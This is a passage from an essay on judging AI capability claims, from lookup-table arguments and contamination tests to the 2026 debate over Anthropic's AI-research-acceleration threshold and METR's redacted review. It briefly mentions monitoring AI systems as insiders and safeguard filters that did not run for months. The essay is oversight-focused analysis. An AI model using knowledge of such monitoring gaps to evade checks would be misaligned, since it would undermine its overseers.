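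Block's imagined machine would pass an hour-long Turing test by looking up replies its programmers wrote in advance, yet he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concludes that behaviour alone can't guarantee intelligence, because how a system produces its behaviour also matters.

Block estimates that the table would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Its size doesn't weaken his argument, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

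In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) accepts this and asks what a judge could conclude about a machine small enough to fit in the universe. His argument has a sampling step and a counting step.

If a machine can handle at most half of all possible conversations, the chance that it responds sensibly in at least 75 of 100 randomly chosen ones is less than 1 in 500, and shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. A good record on a random sample is therefore strong evidence that the machine can also handle most untested conversations.

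A table needs an entry for each of those untried conversations. English carries about one bit of information per character, which means that each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible texts. There are then about 2ⁿ plausible texts of *n* characters. Shieber puts a generous upper limit of 10²⁰⁰ bits on the information the universe could store. The table fills the universe when

2ⁿ = 10²⁰⁰, so *n* = 200 × log₂ 10 ≈ 664

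Shieber rounds this to 670 characters, or about 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would be about 4,000 characters, still less than five minutes of conversation. Shieber's blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) describes a later calculation that cuts the limit to a few seconds.

By the same arithmetic, a language model stored in a one-terabyte file, which has 8 × 10¹² bits, could hold a complete table for only about 43 characters of text, the length of a short sentence. A model that converses well on any topic therefore can't be looking up every reply.

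Shieber's argument excludes only a complete table, but Block also describes a hybrid that combines a smaller table with a bag of tricks like ELIZA's. Block suggests that the hybrid might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop listening. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects that the thought experiment has to use an exhaustive table, not a vaguely imagined set of tricks. That rule is fair for the philosophical argument, but sceptics suspect that language models rely on just such a mixture of memory and tricks.

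Block has another example that doesn't depend on a huge memory. A computer could calculate the movements of every particle in a person's body and type whatever that person would type. Block thinks this machine wouldn't be intelligent either, though many people would disagree. Shieber claims only to have answered the argument from the table, and accepts that another argument might succeed.

Others reject the idea that intelligence must lie behind the behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the table machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model can produce new information by imitating people's step-by-step thinking, so the imitation is itself a kind of reasoning.

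The employer can decide whether to hire without settling any of this. But it does need to meet Shieber's condition that the questions can be about anything and that the machine can't predict them. Shieber points out that a transcript really convinces only the person who asked the questions, because a conversation limited to topics the machine handles well looks just as impressive to an outsider. Company demonstrations have the same weakness.

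### Memorised answers

The employer already guards against memorised answers by using tasks newer than the system's training data. If a system scores lower on new tasks than on old ones, the old questions or answers may have been in its training data (contamination), or the new tasks may be harder.

Comparing models with people helps to tell competence from imitation. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics exam for school pupils. People did better on the 2025 exam, which suggests that it was easier, but models did worse. This suggests that the models had seen some of the 2024 questions or answers.

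The employer could do the same. Suppose the system fixes 80 of 100 old public bug reports and 60 of 100 new private ones, while engineers who have seen neither set fix 70 of the old and 68 of the new. The system's score drops by 20 points and the engineers' by 2, so about 18 points of the drop are specific to the system. If all the results are independent, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 0 to 36 points, so a hundred tasks of each kind are barely enough to detect even a large leak.

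Evaluators can also check directly whether the test leaked into the training data. A developer can search that data for long runs of words that match the test, although this misses paraphrases and translations. Test writers can put a unique random string in the test files so that developers can filter out any page that contains it. A model that can recite the string has probably seen the files.

Evaluators who can't search the training data can still check whether a model has seen a test, if they can obtain the probabilities the model assigns to text. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. If the order of the questions is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the test should be no more likely to favour the published order than any other. The evaluator shuffles the questions 99 times and compares the probabilities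 of all 100 orders. If the model had never seen the test, the published order would rank first only 1% of the time. The check can miss a leak if the model saw the questions separately or in a different order.

A clean result on all of these checks doesn't rule out what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* explains that a model may piece together the answer to a question it has never seen from the answers to similar ones. For example, a new bug report about a very common kind of bug differs from earlier reports only in its details.

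### Altered problems

Evaluators can test for this by altering familiar problems, much as Harding and Sharadin do to check whether a model is trying.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 school maths problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions. The researchers also tested models on problems with irrelevant remarks added. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Such remarks cut accuracy by up to 65%, and the researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

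That conclusion hasn't held up well. Even in 2024, new names and numbers barely affected GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study. *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (Ivanova et al., 2025) reanalysed the results and found that most individual models' drops were small enough to be due to chance. Some of the new numbers were also larger, which made the arithmetic harder. The irrelevant remarks did expose a real weakness in the models of the time, but that is weak evidence about systems that now help to prove research-level theorems. The method is still useful, and the employer can easily apply it by renaming the variables in a program or moving the fault to another file.

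Mitchell's work with Martha Lewis shows why people should take the altered test too. They started with puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *pqrs* change to?" and then gave the solver a made-up alphabet, with some letters reordered or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as on the original puzzles, but the GPT models they tested did substantially worse. Since people's scores held steady, the models probably did worse because the alphabet was unfamiliar, not because the puzzles were harder.

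The person who writes the new items can also bias the result. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) tests whether models can suggest good names for functions they haven't seen. The researchers wrote these functions themselves, expecting the models to fail, and they warn that they may have unintentionally made the names hard to guess. They recommend that someone who doesn't know the hypothesis write such items. An easier check is to ask people to guess the names from what each function does, and see whether they also find the new ones harder.

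### Shortcuts and Clever Hans

Psychologists who study animals have dealt with shortcuts for more than a century. Clever Hans was a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic, tell the time and recognise playing cards, tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1904 official investigators concluded that the abilities were genuine, partly because the horse could perform without its trainer.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation in 1907. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was watching for tiny changes of expression that showed when to stop tapping. The questioners made these changes unknowingly, and Pfungst couldn't suppress his own even when he tried.

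Pfungst exposed the trick by removing one possible clue at a time. More questions of the same kind would never have exposed it, because the horse would have kept answering them correctly. An evaluator can also remove clues when testing a language model. If a model beats chance on a multiple-choice test after the evaluator deletes the questions, the answer options must contain a clue. The employer could withhold the bug report and the faulty behaviour it describes. If the system's fixes still pass, the scoring probably accepts changes unrelated to the reported bug.

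Finding the right control can take years. Mitchell describes a 2007 experiment in which babies watched a wooden circle try to climb a hill. One shape helped it up and another pushed it down. The babies usually reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer helpful behaviour. In 2012 another group noticed that the circle had bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When it bounced in both scenes, the babies showed no preference. The original team's lead author replied with new experiments in 2015. In 2024 a much larger replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

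Mitchell complains that this kind of back-and-forth is rare in AI, where conferences tend to treat replication as unoriginal. Her six principles for testing machines come largely from this tradition. She advises evaluators to watch for their own tendency to see machines as human, run controls for other explanations, vary the test items, investigate how the system gets its answers, separate competence from performance, and study failures.

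Which tasks a system fails can be as informative as its score. GPT-4, for example, made more mistakes when the correct answer was text that would rarely appear in training data than it did on an equivalent task with a more common answer. If a system fails mostly in rarely used programming languages, an employer has reason to suspect that it relies on familiar examples, and should expect problems if the employer's own code is unusual.

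### Potemkin understanding

Altered problems test whether a model can still solve a problem after its details change. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that can define a concept can also use it.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that short exams work for people because people tend to misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions reveal the mistake. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, it could answer those questions correctly and still get the concept wrong. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress a Russian empress.

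"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. It then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had correctly defined.

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
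| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The rate in the top row is the share of wrong answers, doubled so that 1 corresponds to guessing, which would get half of these yes-or-no questions wrong.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when asked to complete a poem, and then recognised that its answer didn't rhyme. In a test of how common such contradictions are, models wrote examples and later judged them. They disagreed with themselves about 11% of the time on average, with GPT-4o at about 32% and o3-mini, a reasoning model, at less than 2%. Some of the failures therefore come from inconsistency rather than a stable wrong idea.

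*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that nobody gave these tasks to people. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The critique also argues that the doubling makes the results look worse than they are. It goes too far by halving all three rates, because the paper's caption mentions doubling only for the yes-or-no task. It still says that people would probably make fewer errors than the models.

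The missing human baseline is a serious gap. Mancoridis and colleagues claim that no human would give these combinations of answers, and they support this with examples of mistakes that seem obvious. Selected examples can't show how often people who know a definition fail to apply it. Even without a human baseline, the results show that for these models, mostly from 2024, a correct definition was weak evidence that the model could use the concept. An employer would likewise learn more about a system's debugging ability by giving it bugs to fix than by interviewing it about debugging.

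### When competence looks like failure

Evaluators can also mistake competence for failure, as in Firestone's example of the baby who drops a toy. Mitchell found a similar case when testing models on image versions of the simplified ARC puzzles. Some models gave the correct rule but then produced a wrong answer because they got the size of the grid wrong.

A dispute in 2025 shows how hard this error is to diagnose. Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made gradually harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always succeeded with 5 disks and almost never with 8 or more. As the puzzles got harder, the models at first reasoned for longer, but near the point where their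 accuracy collapsed they reasoned less, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* took this as further evidence that such models can't reason reliably about problems unlike those in their training.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by the model Claude Opus, blamed the tests for the models' failures. In some runs, models had written that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, whose full solution takes 32,767 moves, several models nearly always succeeded. Another puzzle, ferrying pairs of people across a river in a boat that holds three, has no solution with six or more pairs, yet the researchers had counted the models' failures on these versions. *Rethinking the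 Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also found that some of the puzzles were unsolvable.

Lawsen later called the reply a joke filled with errors, according to The Decoder, and Marcus dismissed it for that reason in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Its point about impossible puzzles is still correct, but that doesn't explain the failures on solvable ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed, usually after about four moves, on a puzzle with three pairs that can be solved in 11.

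Output limits explain less of the models' failure on the Tower of Hanoi than Lawsen first suggested. At about 10 tokens per move, the limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and the models failed with far fewer. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the puzzle with a limit of 30,000 tokens, found that no answer reached it, and concluded that token limits weren't the main cause of failure. Models can still stop before they reach the limit, though, as some did.

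Occasional slips could also produce a sudden collapse. Suppose a model knows the method and makes each move correctly 99% of the time.

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

A person copying out a thousand Tower of Hanoi moves by hand would probably make mistakes too, but a constant error rate per move doesn't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

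The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, accepts the experiments as far as they went, but objects to calling a failure to list every step a failure to reason. His objection seems right. The experiments showed that these models were unreliable at carrying out long procedures without running code. Lawsen's programs showed that the models could produce the method, but this isn't clear evidence of reasoning, because Tower of Hanoi programs appear in many textbooks. A better test would use an unfamiliar puzzle with confirmed solutions, and ask for both a program and a list of moves. The program matters more for most jobs, since the system can run it.

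### Looking inside the model

If two explanations predict the same answers, researchers can sometimes tell them apart by looking at how the model produces those answers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

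This experiment gives stronger evidence than just observing the Texas pattern, because a pattern could be present without affecting the answer. Changing the pattern changed the answer as two-step reasoning predicts. The researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using memory and reasoning together.

Asking the model how it works is a poor substitute for examining its internal computation. When the researchers asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. Internally, one path had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, using what amounts to a small memorised table for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Such a table helps with any sum with those last digits, including sums the model has never seen. Memorisation within a general method can be part of real competence, as it is for people who know their times tables.

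This kind of evidence is still hard to get for the abilities that thresholds cover. The researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were short. Nobody has traced in the same detail how a model fixes a bug over two days. Outside evaluators also usually can't examine the internals of a company's models.

### Results nobody had

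A system can't have memorised an answer that didn't yet exist. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported the result in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

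Block's table could hardly have produced this proof, because the table contains only what its programmers thought of, and mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. Shortcuts are also very unlikely, because the checker rejects any invalid step. People still had to confirm that the statement in Lean really was the Riemann hypothesis, but that is much easier than checking the proof by eye.

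The proof shows less clearly what Claude can do alone. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so the result shows what Claude can do with an expert mathematician. The proof also doesn't show how often the same method would fail on other hard problems.

A new result can also contain a borrowed idea. Block describes a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. His games look brilliant, but the skill belongs to the grandmasters. Two disputes in 2026 were about whether AI systems had done something similar.

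On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his and Alpöge's unpublished work. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months couldn't have influenced its model.

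Later that month, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists use to edit genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

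In both cases an idea could have reached the agents through the training data, through material they could access during the search, or through people who chose what they should look for. The companies' denials mostly concern the first two routes. Human guidance is harder to rule out, because a researcher who has heard that an approach is promising can point the agents towards it without giving them a document. To settle the question, outsiders would need the agents' full instructions, the records of their work, and dated evidence of who knew what before the search began.

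Who deserves credit for a discovery is partly separate from what the model can do. If the Copenhagen team found the enzyme system first and Claude then found it independently, the team has priority, but Claude has still shown it can make the discovery. Even if OpenAI's agents started from Buckmaster's method, they turned it into a complete proof that passed a computer check. That would be good evidence that they can carry out difficult mathematics, but much weaker evidence that they can come up with the approach. A threshold for automated research depends on both abilities, so a company that wants to count a discovery towards that threshold should record, before the search starts, every idea that people give the agents.

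## How thresholds have been declared met or not met

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each applied stricter safeguards to a new model without finding that it had crossed a threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic declared a threshold met without finding that any current model had met it. In both of Anthropic's cases the measured result was just below the threshold, so the decision depended on how the company handled uncertainty.

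### Acting on a capability nobody could rule out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. It said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons, though it had not concluded that the model had done so. It had ruled this out for every previous model.

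Part of the evidence was an uplift trial reported in the model's system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Small groups had up to two days to write a plan for a harmful biological scenario, and graders scored the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.7 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.5 |

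Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was slightly below 2.8. It would have reached 2.8 if the people using Opus 4 had averaged 70%, or the people without it 22%. Chance can easily produce differences of that size in small groups, and Anthropic treated the result as too close to 2.8 to rule the capability out. Anthropic kept the ordinary safeguards for Sonnet 4, which had a ratio of 1.7.

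The upper mark of 5 was much less useful because no model could have reached it on this measure. The control group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score would give a ratio of only 4. Evaluators who set marks in advance should check that a perfect score would reach them.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a computer to carry out tasks. It treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry and switched on the safeguards that go with that rating. OpenAI described this as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its definition of "High".

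These were sensible decisions if a miss would be far worse than a false alarm. But a precautionary decision only protects people where the company applies the safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that the blocking filters it introduced in May 2025 did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months.

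### A staff survey and a factor of 2

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has a longer record. In a February 2026 risk report, the company argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey of staff who used the model.

METR reviewed that argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and there were problems with how the questions were framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

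Suppose a company asks 16 people whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and 15 say no and one leaves the question blank. Reporting "none of 16" instead of "none of 15" only lowers the 95% upper limit on the share who would say yes from 18% to 17%, though readers may wonder whether the company made other errors in its own favour. The sample size matters more, because even if all 15 people say no, almost one in five of their colleagues could disagree.

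METR said that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion for other reasons, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey, all of which readers saw only in summary.

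By August the issue METR had raised was central. In its next public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

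METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that they had already crossed what METR calls Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations nevertheless leaned towards "not crossed" for that date.

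Anthropic treated the two close results in opposite ways. In 2025, it judged a ratio of 2.5 too close to the mark of 2.8 to call, and added safeguards. In August 2026, it said publicly that a figure just under 2 was "not yet" 2. Between the two decisions, it had changed its policy to put more of the burden of proof on showing that a threshold had been crossed.

### METR's investigation

METR then studied the acceleration itself. Between 12 August and 29 October, it had the equivalent of two or three full-time staff inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). These staff conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

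METR did not try the unreleased models itself, but it saw their benchmark scores and learned when most Anthropic staff had got access to them, so it could place them on the same timeline as the public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model. Adding recent internal models raised the figure to about 1.9.

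The table shows estimates of how fast Anthropic's models were improving after October 2025, divided by the rate before.

| Basis of the estimate | New rate ÷ old rate |
|---|---|
| AECI scores, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores, METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

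The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing those assumptions produces the range in the second row, and METR said that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The first row alone therefore makes the measurement look more precise than it was.

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

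METR's overall judgement also rests on evidence that it could not publish. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, without mentioning that limit.

### Met by the company, but not by a model

Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared the threshold met in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared the successive versions.

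| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
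| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two rows are consistent because Anthropic's policy has two routes to the threshold. One is replacing the company's whole research staff, which Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing. The other is a doubled rate of progress, which is judged across a series of models. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" that doubling for the policy to apply, so the company can cross the threshold before any particular model has shown it.

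Allowing expectations to count makes sense for a threshold of this kind. If a doubling in the speed of research takes six months to appear in benchmark scores, a company that waits for the scores acts six months late and makes a year's worth of ordinary progress in that time. Anthropic makes a related point in its filing, where it writes that much of the evidence "is derived from lagging indicators".

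But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't say which future models it means, how large an acceleration it expects from them, or when. If progress slowed next year, nobody outside the company could tell whether the forecast had been wrong. Anthropic could fix this by publishing a number and a date, such as the AECI score it expects its best model to reach by June.

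The type of document also matters. A company selling shares can face lawsuits if it leaves out a serious risk, which gives it a reason to declare the threshold met when in doubt. It may have another reason if it wants investors to believe that its research is speeding up. Neither motive makes the determination false. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

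Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It also plans security research, systematic assessments of its models' alignment, and risk reports with outside review. According to the filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

### How much hung on the choice of baseline

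METR's main estimate of 1.9 is just below 2, but its interval extends well above 2. If we treat that interval as roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true ratio had about a 40% chance of being above 2. Under the cost rule, a company should act at 40% if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold meant as an early warning easily meets that condition, so the argument over whether 1.97 counts as 2 should have mattered very little.

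The baseline matters more. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of LessWrong comments that redraws METR's chart in several ways, gives the recent trend as 29 AECI points a year. At a ratio of 1.9, the old rate would be about 15 points a year. An old rate of 14.5 would make the ratio exactly 2, and an old rate of 18 would make it 1.6. METR acknowledged that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later increase.

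A one-time jump in scores can also look like a faster rate of progress. dprkay suspects a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, along with a moderate acceleration, and fits the data quite well with a jump and a new slope 1.63 times the old one. For example, if an index rising 15 points a year jumps 7 points once and then continues at 15, it gains 22 points in the first year, nearly 1.5 times the usual gain. Over two years it gains 37 points instead of 30, only 1.2 times as much. METR found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a jump alone.

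The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more serious challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running set of comments begun in 2024. Epoch AI had found that the best ECI score across all companies began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no acceleration then, but showed one of about the same size in late 2025, which is visible even in the public ECI. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

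If the speed-up came from reasoning training, the verdict could change, because Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace the company reached without much help from AI. The speed-up would belong in that baseline, and the company would need to double its speed again to cross the threshold. The faster pace has lasted a year, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted too. If AI assistance is driving the change, progress should keep accelerating as the assistants get stronger, whereas a delayed benefit from a training method would produce a faster but fairly steady pace.

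### How much was due to AI

METR and Anthropic both accept part of this objection. In its August report, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the 2025 speed-up, though it believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. METR thinks non-AI factors probably played a large role in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain.

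METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the explanation, but other causes were harder to separate. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

Under a strict reading of Anthropic's policy, an 80% share would fall short of the threshold, because the policy compares the current pace with what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. If the pace has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would still be 1.2 times the old one. AI has therefore multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which is less than the required doubling. But the policy also says that automation only has to be a plausible cause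 of a substantial part of the doubling, which suggests a looser test.

Cotra (2026) takes the looser view, that the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she concluded on 6 November that the threshold "has already been crossed", four days before Anthropic said so. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

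Cotra also estimated how much the labour of Anthropic's researchers must have sped up if the pace of progress has doubled. AI capability depends on computing power and on better algorithms. If growth in computing power hasn't sped up, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess is that labour today is sped up 10 times.

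That is close to the average estimate from Anthropic's staff, who said in informal emoji polls on Slack that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The agreement only weakly supports Cotra's reading. Her calculation assumes that progress has doubled, so it can't also be evidence for the doubling, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Developers in METR's own trial had believed that AI sped them up when it slowed them down.

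On the public evidence, "probably close to the threshold, and possibly past it" was a fair verdict in early November. Declaring the threshold met was the better choice because the threshold exists to prompt early action. The public case that AI caused most of the acceleration is much weaker than the case that the acceleration happened, because METR's report omits most of the reasons METR found persuasive.

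### Who could see the evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included the forecasts for future models on which Anthropic based its determination a few days later.

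The terms of outside review have varied between METR's reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026.

| | Review of the misalignment section, October | Acceleration assessment, November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report only | Internal data, documents and staff interviews |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information |
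| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the key evidence |

The October terms come from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who expected different terms in future. Only the reviewers with less access could publish everything they wrote. This is a trade-off, because a company will show an outsider more if it can control what the outsider publishes.

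Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. METR reported this explanation without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

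A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the unredacted report or the missing information. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who runs Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, declined to provide either. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Anthropic's reason is plausible where rivals are concerned. A list of what has made its research faster would be valuable to them, and publishing it could speed up the process the threshold is meant to control. But this argues against publication much more than against confidential checking. A parliamentary committee, for example, can take evidence in private and isn't a competitor. Companies also have the most reason to hide the methods that speed up research most, so if Anthropic's reasoning always prevails, the public will know least about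 the largest accelerations.

### A template for a written verdict

A good written verdict states what the company claims and what would show the claim to be wrong, and it needs only six entries. The middle column below is an invented verdict on the employer's system after it completes 150 of its 200 tasks. The last column presents Anthropic's November determination in the same form, using public information.

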